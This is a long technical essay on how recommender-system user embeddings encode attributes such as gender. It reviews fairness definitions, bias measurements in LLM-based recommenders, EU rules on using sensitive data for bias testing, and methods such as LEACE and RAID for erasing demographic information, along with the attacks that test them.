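A platform's user embeddings can reveal a user's gender to someone who steals them, even if the encoded gender doesn't affect what the platform shows that user. Encoded gender causes unfair treatment only if the recommender uses it, the results differ between men and women, and the difference is unjustified.

Suppose a platform recommends jobs based on people's film ratings. The tests described earlier, a probe and a shift along the gender direction, can show that its vectors encode gender and that the recommender uses it. But an artificial shift doesn't show how large the effect is for real users, so the researcher also has to compare the jobs that real men and women see.

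Deciding whether a difference is unfair requires evidence from outside the model. If women see fewer advertisements for engineering jobs, it matters whether women who wanted those jobs missed openings and whether the platform has a good reason for the difference.

A difference in recommendations between demographic groups doesn't prove that user vectors caused it, because the same thing can happen without them. Vassøy and colleagues tested a recommender that has no user vectors and offers everyone the most popular items they haven't already chosen. In synthetic data, it still gave two demographic groups different lists. Members of each group had already chosen many of the popular items that their group preferred, so those items went more often to the other group.

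### Three definitions of fairness

Demographic parity requires every group to have the same chance of each outcome. If A is the attribute and Y is the recommendation, then for any groups a and b and any recommendation y,

P(Y = y | A = a) = P(Y = y | A = b)

An advertisement for an engineering job would have to reach the same share of women as of men.

Equal quality of service requires the recommender to work equally well for each group, even if it recommends different things. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, measure the gap as

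|average of F(u) over group 1 − average of F(u) over group 2|

where F(u) is a measure of quality for user u, such as the share of recommended items that the user went on to choose. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) points out that this gap can be zero while the groups receive different items, which may perpetuate stereotypes.

Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would get the same result if their group membership were different, but it is harder to say what else about them should change too. If we change only the word "woman" in a profile to "man", a recommender that never receives gender passes automatically, even if it uses the films a person has watched as a stand-in for gender. But the same person might have watched different films if she had grown up as a man. Accounting for that requires a model of how gender shapes taste, and nobody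 can check such a model directly.

### What a neutral vector guarantees

Let Z be the user's vector. If the recommender computes Y from Z alone, perhaps with some random choices unrelated to A, then

I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; Z)

The recommendation can't contain more information about the attribute than the vector does. To see why, we can split the information that Z and Y jointly contain about A in two ways:

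I(A; Z) + I(A; Y | Z) = I(A; Y) + I(A; Z | Y)

Once we know Z, the recommendation gives no further information about A, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so the inequality follows. If Z is independent of A, then I(A; Z) = 0, so I(A; Y) = 0 and demographic parity holds.

The independence has to be nearly complete for this to be useful. Suppose a job advertisement reaches 60% of men and 40% of women, in a population with equal numbers of each. Knowing whether someone saw it gives only 0.03 bits of information about their gender, out of a possible 1, so a vector that leaks 0.03 bits could permit a gap of 20 percentage points. If men's and women's vectors form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, a probe with an AUROC of just 0.6 allows a gap of 14 points in a yes-or-no decision.

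The guarantee also fails if the output depends on anything besides the vector. Most recommenders leave out items the user has already chosen, so their output also depends on the user's history. Vassøy and colleagues note that even a recommender that completely ignored demographics would give groups different lists for this reason.

Encoding demographics in user vectors also does not necessarily lead to unequal treatment. A recommender that shows everyone the same job satisfies parity even if one coordinate of each vector encodes the user's gender. How much of the encoded information reaches the recommendations also varies with the data. In one of the synthetic datasets, two protected recommenders revealed about the same amount through their recommendations, although the vectors of one had an AUROC about 0.04 higher. On MovieLens, the comparison between the two methods went the other way.

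### Parity with poor service

Parity can also leave a minority worse off. In a hypothetical example, group A has 800 users, of whom 80% like only action films and 20% like only romances. Group B has 200 users with the opposite split. Each user gets one film.

| Recommender | Shown an action film (A / B) | Shown a film they like (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| Action for everyone | 100% / 100% | 80% / 20% |
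| Everyone's favourite genre | 80% / 20% | 100% / 100% |
| Parity, with as many satisfied users as possible | 80% / 80% | 100% / 40% |
| Parity and equal quality | 50% / 50% | 70% / 70% |

The action-only recommender needs no information about users, so its vectors could encode nothing about their demographics. It achieves parity but fails four in five members of group B.

Better personalisation doesn't remove the problem. The most accurate recommender that satisfies parity gives everyone in group A a film they like, but shows action films to 120 of the 160 romance fans in group B to make the two groups' percentages match. Two people with identical tastes then get different films because they belong to different groups. Achieving both parity and equal quality requires showing 30% of each group a film they don't like.

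### Careers recommended from ordinary likes

There is little reason to make film recommendations the same for men and women, but unequal career advice matters more. In *Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering*, Islam, Keya and colleagues (2020) studied recommenders that learn user vectors from everyday tastes and then use them for career advice. They trained one model on MovieLens ratings to recommend occupations and another on Facebook likes to recommend college majors. Someone who likes the Barbie page is more likely to be a woman, and women are less likely to study computer science, so liking that page can affect which majors the model recommends.

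They made two corrections. One removes the gender direction from the vectors. The other penalises the career recommender during training for giving men and women different predicted probabilities. They measured the remaining disparity for each occupation or major with a number ε, the smallest value for which

e^(−ε) ≤ (average probability for men) / (average probability for women) ≤ e^ε

and the same holds for the probabilities of not being a match. At ε = 0 the averages are equal, and at ε = 0.188 one can be about 21% higher than the other. The table gives the mean ε, with accuracy in brackets. Accuracy is how often a person's real occupation was in the top 5 of 17, or their real major in the top 10 when ranked against 100 others.

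| Correction | Occupations, MovieLens | Majors, Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.188 (66.7%) | 0.376 (55.9%) |
| Direction removed from vectors | 0.097 (66.7%) | 0.363 (55.7%) |
| Penalty on unequal outputs | 0.120 (66.5%) | 0.314 (55.6%) |
| Both | 0.083 (67.0%) | 0.302 (55.1%) |

On MovieLens, removing the gender direction nearly halved the disparity without reducing accuracy. This is good evidence that vectors learned from films were skewing the career recommendations. On Facebook, removing it made little difference, and most of the improvement came from the penalty on outputs. Gender may have been encoded in other directions there, or the skew may have come mainly from the majors themselves.

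The majors recommended to men and women also became more alike. An uncorrected model that learned likes and majors together most often recommended subjects such as computer science, law and finance to men, and nursing, elementary education and cosmetology to women. Only psychology appeared in both top-ten lists. With both corrections, the lists shared eight subjects, but computer science dropped off the men's list and did not appear on the women's.

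Islam and colleagues also report that women made up 27% of the Facebook users who studied computer science, and 48% of the users to whom the corrected model recommended it first. The 27% figure describes what users studied, not what the uncorrected model recommended, so the comparison doesn't show how much the correction changed the recommendations. About 62% of the Facebook users with a listed major were women, so if men and women were equally likely to get computer science as their top recommendation, women would make up 62% of that group rather than 50%. Under the corrected model, a man was still about 1.8 times as likely as a woman to get that recommendation.

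A deeper problem with the accuracy scores is that a model scores well by predicting the occupation or major people already have, and so by reproducing whatever influences led them there. A recommender that introduced women to careers they would have enjoyed but never considered would not score any higher for doing so.

### Matched prompts and hidden states

Recommenders built on language models allow a more controlled test, in which researchers change only a user's stated identity. *Fair on the Surface?* (August 2026) does this with a benchmark called FAIRGAP.

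Each prompt lists up to 20 films, books or games that a real user liked and asks for ten more. One sentence describes the user's gender (woman or man), age (20s or 50s) or race (white or Black). The researchers ran the matched prompts on six open-weight models, which gave 54 combinations of model, item type and attribute.

They compared the two lists of recommendations using rank-biased overlap:

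RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A_d

Here A_d is the share of the first d titles that the two lists have in common, the sum runs from d = 1 to 10, and p = 0.9, which gives the top of the list more weight. The output gap is 1 − RBO. As printed, the formula would give two identical lists a gap of 0.35, but the researchers treat identical lists as having a gap of 0 and report averages as low as 0.07, so they presumably rescaled it. After rescaling, two lists that differ only in the order of their top two titles have a gap of 0.15.

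The hidden gap is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the hidden states at the end of the two prompts, averaged over four layers with more weight on those where a linear probe predicts the attribute better. The table gives the average output gap across the six models, followed by the average rank correlation between users' output gaps and hidden gaps.

| Items | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
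| Films | 0.45 (0.12) | 0.63 (0.12) | 0.71 (0.22) |
| Books | 0.68 (0.07) | 0.82 (0.07) | 0.84 (0.06) |
| Games | 0.68 (0.12) | 0.58 (0.13) | 0.41 (0.04) |

One sentence about identity changed the lists substantially, but the size of the change correlated only weakly with how far the hidden state moved. The correlation was above 0.22 in only 10 of the 54 combinations and never exceeded 0.38.

In the test of Llama 3.1 8B on films and gender, the researchers also split users at the median hidden gap and the median output gap. The two splits disagreed for 48% of users, compared with the 50% expected if the gaps were unrelated. About half of the users in that 48% had a large hidden gap and a small output gap, a pattern the paper calls "silent internal bias". However, "large" only means above the median for this model, so the hidden change may still be slight.

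The correlation also depends on which hidden state researchers use. In the same test, it was 0.06 with the hidden state at the end of the prompt, 0.18 with the average over the whole prompt, and −0.24 with the average over the words that stated the gender. So the weak link between the two gaps may partly reflect a poor choice of hidden state.

The researchers then removed the gender direction from the five layers where it was strongest.

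| Model and items | Hidden gap | Output gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.0068 → 0.0009 | 0.40 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.0032 → 0.0019 | 0.38 → 0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.0011 → 0.0001 | 0.36 → 0.76 |

The gap in the models' hidden representations shrank every time, but the recommendations for "a woman" and "a man" moved further apart. A correction's effect on the representation is therefore not a reliable way to judge whether it works. The result doesn't show that the models became more biased, though. Removing a direction from five layers may have made their answers less stable, and the researchers didn't remove random directions for comparison. They suggest rewriting the prompt instead, but their 5% figure for the improvement is an estimate.

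The output gaps have a similar weakness, because the researchers didn't change an irrelevant sentence to see how much the lists would change anyway. The gaps also measure the size of a change but not its direction. If the word "woman" changed every list in a different, arbitrary way, each user's gap could be large even though women and men as groups received much the same titles. Showing unequal treatment would require evidence that the changes consistently favour one group.

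### Four views of fair recommendation

Leaving a sensitive attribute out of a recommender's inputs is not enough to ensure fairness, because other data can reveal it. User histories revealed gender in the Spotify study, and survey answers revealed age in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*. Leaving the attribute out does have benefits. A recommender that never receives gender can't treat two people with identical histories differently because of it. The rule is also easy to check, and the platform doesn't have to collect sensitive data to follow it.

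Others want the representation itself to be neutral. The information inequality supports this approach, which would protect people from every system that later uses the vectors, including systems nobody has thought of yet. It would also prevent the attribute inference described in the previous section. In practice, however, methods rarely remove all the demographic information, and they may also remove useful information about taste. Even removing all of it would achieve only parity, which served group B badly in the film example.

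A third view is that only outcomes matter, since people see recommendations, not vectors. The FAIRGAP results support this, because a test of the hidden states alone would have counted removing the gender direction as a success. But an audit of outcomes covers only the outputs it measures. Vassøy and colleagues looked at each user's top 40 items and acknowledge that differences may exist further down. A recommender that passes may also fail after an update, or once another team uses its vectors to target advertisements.

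Many differences in taste are legitimate, and a recommender that ignores them gives people things they don't want. Islam and colleagues accept this for films and Facebook pages, and say that demographic parity is appropriate only when preferences have no legitimate relationship to the attribute. But recorded preferences also reflect what people had the chance to choose. Vassøy and colleagues give the example of careers, where the data may exaggerate the difference between men's and women's interests because many occupations used to be more segregated by gender than they are now.

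It seems reasonable to choose between measuring quality and measuring exposure according to the stakes. For films, unequal recommendation quality is a better warning sign than unequal exposure, because someone who sees fewer action films has usually lost nothing. For jobs, housing or credit, people can't choose an opportunity they never see, so a difference in exposure needs a justification even if every group clicks on its recommendations equally often. Someone still has to decide which items are low-stakes and which are high-stakes, and some, such as programming tutorials, could be classed as either.

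### Why testing needs labels

Whichever view a company takes, it can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, illustrates this with a fictional case modelled on a real Dutch audit. An agency pays larger grants to students who live away from their parents and uses an AI system to look for false claims. The system's only inputs are a student's age, type of education and distance from the parents' home. Any of these could be a proxy for ethnicity, meaning that it correlates with ethnicity closely enough to stand in for it. The agency can find out only by comparing the inputs with the students' actual ethnicity.

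If the system flags students of one ethnicity much more often, the agency may be committing indirect discrimination. In EU law, this roughly means a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages people with a protected characteristic without adequate justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. A user embedding could lead to indirect discrimination in the same way, except that the possible proxies are combinations of hundreds of unnamed coordinates instead of three familiar facts.

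The EU's anti-discrimination directives cover age, disability, gender, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. As van Bekkum notes, all of these except age and gender are also special categories of data under Article 9 of the GDPR. A company can therefore test its recommender for gender and age bias under the ordinary data protection rules, but it needs an exception to test for bias by ethnicity. Region is in neither list, though a postal code can be a proxy for ethnicity. Explicit consent is one exception, but companies often can't obtain legally valid consent, and users who agree may differ from those who refuse.

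Some researchers try to improve fairness without demographic labels. *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (2025) uses several language-model agents to infer users' attributes, then trains the recommender to be independent of them. This avoids asking users for their attributes but still infers them, and the EU rulings described earlier suggest that a guess about someone's ethnicity would be protected data too.

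Inferred labels can also distort an audit. Suppose a recommender shows a job to 50% of men and 30% of women, the groups are equal in size, and the labels are right 80% of the time. If the errors are random, the measured gap is 12 percentage points instead of 20. But errors are unlikely to be random when labels are inferred from taste. A woman with stereotypically male tastes is more likely to be labeled a man, which can make the groups look more different than they are.

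### The EU exception for bias testing

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally let providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many of those used in employment, education and essential services. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

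Article 4a also covers companies that use high-risk systems, as well as the providers and users of other AI systems and models. They may process special categories of data to look for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article emphasizes systems whose outputs influence their future inputs. Recommenders fit that description because people can click only on what they are shown. A company with a job recommender could probably rely on the exception, but one with a film recommender might struggle to show that the biases are serious enough.

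The processing must be strictly necessary, and the company must be unable to detect and correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must use pseudonyms or similar protections, restrict access, and record why it needed the data. It must not share the data with other parties, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

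The European Commission had proposed a looser standard, under which processing needed only to be "necessary". The EU's data protection authorities objected in January 2026, according to the National Law Review. The Parliament and the Council restored "strictly necessary", according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

Two of the conditions could make recommenders hard to audit. The ban on passing data to other parties may prevent a company from giving ethnicity labels to an independent auditor, depending on how regulators treat contractors. A platform that retrains its recommender every week also needs the labels for repeated tests, but it may have to delete them after fixing the first problem it finds.

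Article 4a also states that its extension to other systems creates no obligation to test for bias. Article 10 does require providers of high-risk systems to test for bias, but the same regulation postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

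## Removing demographic information and checking that it is gone

A platform that finds that its user embeddings encode gender may want to remove that information. Erasure means changing the embeddings so that a specified class of probes can no longer predict the attribute from them. The class matters because a nonlinear probe can succeed where a linear one fails.

Deleting records and retraining doesn't remove demographic information from user embeddings. *LEGO* (2025) points out that gender was never explicitly in the training data, so even a recommender retrained from scratch will learn it again from users' behaviour. The alternative, called attribute unlearning, either changes how the model learns the embeddings or edits them after training.

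### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training, which Resheff and colleagues and PrivNet both used in some form, sets a recommender with parameters θ against a gender predictor with parameters φ:

predictor: choose φ to minimise L_attr(θ, φ)

recommender: choose θ to minimise L_rec(θ) − λ L_attr(θ, φ)

L_rec is the recommendation loss, L_attr is the predictor's loss, and λ sets how much recommendation quality the platform will give up for privacy. Training alternates between updating the two models.

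The recommender is trained against only this one predictor, which has to keep adjusting to vectors that change at every step. If the predictor ends up at chance, gender may be gone from the vectors, or the predictor may not have adjusted fast enough. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* that the second can happen. They trained text classifiers on tweets against a predictor of the author's demographics until that predictor did no better than chance. They then froze the representations and trained a new classifier on them, which recovered the demographics well above chance.

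Adversarial training can make the leak worse even when it defeats its own predictor. Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, attacked a neural recommender trained on data from 130,046 Last.fm listeners. Their balanced accuracy for gender (the average of the accuracies for men and women, which is 50% for guessing) rose from 71.6% on the unprotected vectors to 98.2% after adversarial training. Resheff and colleagues saw a similar rise at one setting. A likely reason is that the recommender gains most when the predictor is confidently wrong, so it may push women's vectors to where the predictor expects men and vice versa. A new classifier can then tell the groups apart by learning their swapped positions.

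The type of attacker matters too. *Graph Embedding for Recommendation against Attribute Inference Attacks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested RAP, an adversarially trained recommender, on a MovieLens dataset of 943 users. The attackers saw each user's history and top five recommendations. A neural attacker predicted gender slightly less well for RAP than for an ordinary recommender, with F1 scores of 0.787 and 0.810. But a nearest-neighbour attacker did better against RAP (0.619 compared with 0.561), and so did a decision tree (0.670 compared with 0.651). With about 189 test users, these differences could be chance, but they don't show that RAP protects against attackers it wasn't trained to resist.

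### Projecting the attribute out

Iterative nullspace projection edits finished vectors instead. Cui, Wang and Ning (2026), in *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*, describe the basic method, which has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the attribute. Its weight vector w is the direction it relies on.
2. Remove the part of every user's vector that lies along w.
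3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until the probes fail.

If the rows of a matrix W hold the weights of all the probes, the whole process amounts to

u′ = P u, where P = I − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W

and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

The method can remove more than it needs to. Suppose each user has two independent, normally distributed coordinates, with standard deviations of 1 and 3 within each group, and that men's and women's averages differ by 1 on the first and 3 on the second. The best linear probe identifies gender correctly 76% of the time. After one round of projection, a new probe is still correct 67% of the time, because the first probe's direction differs from the direction between the two groups' averages. A second round removes the only remaining dimension, including all information about taste.

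*LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", introduced a method that needs one step and changes the vectors as little as possible. For two groups, its formula reduces to

u′ = u − [w·(u − μ) / (w·δ)] δ, where w = Σ⁻¹δ

Here μ is the average vector of all users, δ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix. The fraction measures how far a user leans towards one group, and the formula subtracts that multiple of δ from the user's vector. In the two-coordinate example, this makes the groups' averages equal and keeps one of the two dimensions.

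The method relies on the theorem that every group has the same mean vector if and only if no linear probe can beat a constant guess. A probe beats a constant guess if it has a lower expected value of some convex loss, such as the logistic loss that researchers normally use to train probes. Equal means are enough because replacing every user's vector with their group's mean never raises a linear probe's average convex loss. If all the means are equal, the probe then gives everyone the same output, so its original loss was no lower than that of a constant guess. Conversely, if the means differ, a probe can improve on the best constant guess by giving a small weight to the direction in which they differ.

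### What equal means leave behind

Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed values with mean 0, but one has a variance of 1 and the other a variance of 9. A logistic probe fitted to enough users gives the value a weight of zero, so it can't tell the groups apart. But guessing the group with the higher variance whenever the absolute value is above 1.57, and the other group otherwise, is right about 74% of the time. Even a one-sided rule, which guesses the higher-variance group only when the value itself is above 1.57, is right 62% of the time. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it applies to convex losses, and accuracy isn't one.

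In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to vectors that four image models computed from photographs of celebrities' faces, for 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new people, it reached 0.538 to 0.554, and a small neural network reached 0.863 to 0.903. The vectors represent faces rather than users, but the theorem applies to both.

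The linear leak on new people comes from estimation error. According to He and colleagues, when the original signal is strong, the squared gap remaining between the group means is roughly proportional to the number of embedding coordinates divided by the number of people used to fit the eraser. A platform with long vectors and few labelled users should therefore expect more leakage about users who join after the fitting.

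A second problem arises when the attribute is related to something the platform wants to keep. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women like action films, and a recommender computes a score from the vectors that averages 1 for action fans and 0 for everyone else. Men then average 0.6 and women 0.4. Erasure that makes the mean vectors equal has to remove this gap, for example by lowering every man's score by 0.2. Male action fans then score lower on average than female action fans, so anyone who knows that a user likes action films can use the score to help guess their gender.

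He and his colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear scores. If taste and gender are associated, vectors with equal means for men and women must either lose the linear signal about taste or reveal something about gender among people with the same taste. They propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that equalises the means within each taste group instead. This keeps the information about gender that taste carries and removes the rest.

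### Adding noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect a result. A randomised procedure f satisfies it with privacy budget ε if

Pr[f(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε Pr[f(D′) ∈ O]

for every set of outputs O and any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. A smaller budget means more noise and stronger privacy. In a local version, each user's data get noise before they reach the recommender, and the same inequality must hold for any two users' data.

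Zhang and colleagues' recommender, GERAI, adds noise to users' features, which include gender, age and occupation, with a local privacy budget of 20. It also adds noise to the loss function during training, with a privacy budget of 0.4.

The second budget is strict only for a single training example, which consists of a user, an item they chose and one they didn't. It limits the effect of one example to a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5. For a user with 100 examples, the limit for the whole history is e^40, which is no practical limit. The budget for features allows a given output to be about 485 million times as likely for one user's features as for another's. The formal guarantee therefore establishes little about these users' privacy, and the evidence for GERAI has to come from the attacks.

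Even a strong guarantee would let an attacker infer much about a person because, as He and colleagues note, differential privacy permits conclusions that follow from statistics about a population. If other users' data show that 80% of a film's fans are women, an attacker can infer that anyone known to like the film is probably a woman, even if the platform never had that person's data.

In the tests with five recommendations, a neural attacker's F1 for gender was 0.851 against an unprotected graph network and 0.760 against GERAI. With GERAI, the share of held-out films that appeared in the top five fell from 0.365 to 0.333. But the graph network took gender as an input. The attacker scored 0.810 against an ordinary recommender that didn't, so just leaving gender out gives nearly half of GERAI's improvement. All the attackers also saw the user's full history, and no change to the recommender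 can hide what that history reveals.

### Newer methods and their numbers

RAID tries to make the groups' vectors follow the same distribution, without an opposing predictor. It minimises

L_rec + η Σ W₂²(P_i, P*)

where P_i is the distribution of vectors in group i, P* is a common target and η sets the strength of the protection. W₂² is the squared Wasserstein distance, the smallest average squared distance that vectors would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Feng and colleagues choose a target that lies closer to the larger groups, so that fewer users move far, and that stays spread out, so that differences in taste survive. Matching whole distributions is a stricter aim than matching means, and it would rule out the example with variances of 1 and 9.

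The table gives their results for gender with the neural recommender. The attacker is a small neural network trained after the defence. The hit rate is how often the item a user chose next appears in the top ten.

| Defence | MovieLens 1M: attacker's balanced accuracy | MovieLens 1M: hit rate | Last.fm: attacker's balanced accuracy | Last.fm: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 10.6% | 71.6% | 10.7% |
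| Noise added to the model's vectors | 73.4% | 1.5% | 67.8% | 8.7% |
| Attribute unlearning after training | 50.0% | 8.0% | 70.1% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 51.8% | 9.8% | 98.2% | 10.4% |
| RAID | 50.0% | 9.8% | 50.0% | 10.4% |

On MovieLens, adding noise ruined the recommendations and barely hindered the attacker. Attribute unlearning after training edits the finished vectors without access to the original data. It worked on MovieLens but did almost nothing on Last.fm, so a defence that works on one dataset may need to be tested again on another.

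RAID has the best combination of scores, though it didn't always succeed. When Feng and colleagues used a graph-based recommender on Last.fm, the attacker still reached 64.4%. When they tried other attackers on MovieLens 1M, boosted decision trees reached 53.5% and a support vector machine scored 41.0%, well below guessing.

An attacker who noticed a score that far below 50% could reverse every guess and be right 59% of the time, so the score isn't reassuring. The low score may be a side effect of the defence. If men and women have the same average vector across all users, any small difference between their averages in the probe's training set must be reversed among the remaining users. A probe that learns this difference will then tend to guess wrongly on those users.

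For recommenders built on language models, Cui and colleagues extend nullspace projection to nonlinear signals. They add 4,096 random cosine functions of the vector as extra coordinates, so a linear probe on the longer vector can detect many curved patterns in the original. They compute the projection P for the longer vector and keep only the block of P that acts on the original coordinates. They then train small adapters, which restore some of the lost recommendation quality.

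On MovieLens 1M, the unprotected model picked the right next film out of 100 candidates 58.0% of the time, and a probe's AUROC for gender was 21.9 points away from 0.5. Removing gender lowered these figures to 39.7% and 0.9 points. When the model removed gender, age and occupation together, accuracy was 56.1% and the average distance from 0.5 was 0.17 points.

There are two reasons to doubt these leakage figures. The first is that Cui and colleagues treat the block they keep as a projection, but in general it isn't one. Suppose there is one original coordinate and one extra one, and the probe gives them equal weight. The block then halves the original coordinate, and a new probe can undo this by doubling its weight. With thousands of extra coordinates and only a few probes, the block will nearly always be reversible, so it removes no information by itself, though the later training may have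 removed some.

The other reason is that 0.17 points is suspiciously small. If a probe ranked users at random, its AUROC for gender would differ from 0.5 by about 0.7 points on average even with all 6,040 users in the test, and by more for rare occupations. An average of 0.17 suggests that the probe often gave everyone the same score, which can happen when a probe fails to train. Cui and colleagues also used this measure during training to decide when to recompute the projection, so it isn't an independent check.

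Nonlinear erasure is hard, as results for text show. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested earlier methods on BERT vectors of tweets and short biographies. After erasure by the best of these methods, nonlinear probes could still predict race or gender 8 to 14 percentage points better than always guessing the larger group. Some of the earlier methods project in a space of nonlinear features, as Cui and colleagues do. Akbari and colleagues explain that this protects only against linear probes in that space.

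Obliviator repeatedly retrains an encoder to reduce a measure of dependence that is zero only when the vectors and the attribute are fully independent. In its developers' tests, probes ended up doing no better than always guessing the most common group. But the developers kept erasing until those probes reached that level, so a different attacker would be a better test. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) counts Obliviator among the methods that give only limited guarantees of complete erasure. It derives stronger guarantees, but they apply only if training makes the vectors independent of the attribute.

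### Why a mixed plot proves little

Removing the most obvious trace of gender from embeddings can leave other traces behind. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined word vectors that earlier researchers had debiased by removing or reducing their gender component. Words such as "nurse" and "receptionist" were no longer closer to "she" than to "he". But words with a female stereotype still clustered together, as did words with a male one, so a classifier could tell the two groups apart.

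In that case, the failure was visible as clusters. A plot where the groups look more mixed, like PrivNet's after protection, doesn't show that the removal worked, because erasure tends to leave small differences spread across many dimensions, which t-SNE can hide. Feng and colleagues illustrate RAID with histograms of users along the first principal component. The groups overlap after protection, but the vectors have 32 dimensions, and the attribute could survive in any of the other 31.

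### How to check

The basic check is to repeat the earlier audit on the protected vectors, with new probes at least as strong as any used in the removal. He and colleagues used separate groups of people to fit the eraser, train the attackers and test the attacks. If the platform will release vectors of the same people it used to fit the eraser, it should test attacks on those people too, since they are the ones at risk.

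With 1,200 test users and the same proportions of men and women as MovieLens, an AUROC of 0.52 has a margin of error of about 0.036 either way, so the embeddings may retain no gender information or a modest amount.

Testing one attribute at a time can miss information about combinations of attributes. Suppose one embedding coordinate is +1 for young women and older men, and −1 for young men and older women, with all four groups equal in size. An attacker can't infer gender or age from this coordinate alone, but an attacker who knows a user's age can infer their gender. An auditor should try to predict the combined groups, and repeat the gender test within each age bracket and among users with similar tastes.

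A second experiment by He and colleagues shows why the last of these tests matters. They used chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, with the diagnosis of a collapsed lung as the permitted use and the presence of a chest tube, a sign of past treatment, as the private attribute. After LEACE, an attacker with only the vectors could still predict the tube among patients with the same diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.771, where a safe release would give 0.5. This leak is easy to miss when all patients are tested together, because the attacker's AUROC is then 0.804, lower than the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone.

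The system's outputs also need testing. In the same data, a neural network trained to diagnose collapsed lungs from the erased vectors produced scores that predicted, with an AUROC of 0.880, whether a patient had a chest tube. For a recommender, the equivalent test is the attack on recommendation lists described earlier, run with and without the user's history.

The last check is to measure accuracy separately for each group. LEACE lowered the overall AUROC of a linear classifier for diagnosing collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. The AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.614 for patients with a tube, but only from 0.886 to 0.808 for those without one. A platform that looked only at average recommendation quality could miss a similar drop for one group of users.

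### Costs, and when privacy and fairness part ways

Averaged over four datasets and three recommenders, the quality of the ranked lists fell by 6% with RAID, 9% with attribute unlearning after training, 15% with adversarial training and 59% with noise. How much is lost also depends on the model. Akbari and colleagues removed gender from vectors of biographies while trying to preserve information about the person's profession. They lost much less of that information with vectors from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model than with vectors from BERT. They argue that removing gender conflicts with preserving profession partly because of how a model mixes the two, and not just because gender and profession are related in the world.

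Most of these methods also need demographic labels, so the legal limits on using ethnicity described earlier apply here too. Adding noise doesn't require labels, but checking whether it removed the demographic information does.

Erasure can improve privacy while making treatment less fair. With the chest X-rays, LEACE made it harder to infer whether a patient had a tube, but it also made diagnosis much worse for patients who had one. Similarly, if a job platform equalised men's and women's average vectors, its recommendations could become less useful for women in male-dominated occupations, because the erased direction held some of the information about their work.

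Making recommendations fairer can also leave gender exposed in the user vectors. The penalty Islam and colleagues used to narrow the gender gap in recommended majors doesn't require the vectors to hide gender, so someone who stole them might infer it as easily as before.

Whether TC-LEACE is the right choice depends on what a platform counts as a privacy loss. On the X-rays, a linear classifier predicted the diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.865 after TC-LEACE and 0.731 after LEACE. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the two methods leaked similar amounts of information about the tube. But an attacker with only the vectors could better infer whether a patient had a tube after TC-LEACE, with an AUROC of 0.857 instead of 0.804. That is acceptable if the recipient may know the diagnosis and whatever follows from it, but not if the aim is to stop anyone from learning about the tube by any route.

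Neither version stopped nonlinear attackers, so He and colleagues recommend either nonlinear erasure within groups, which they don't provide, or controls outside the vectors, such as restricted access and data-use agreements with recipients.
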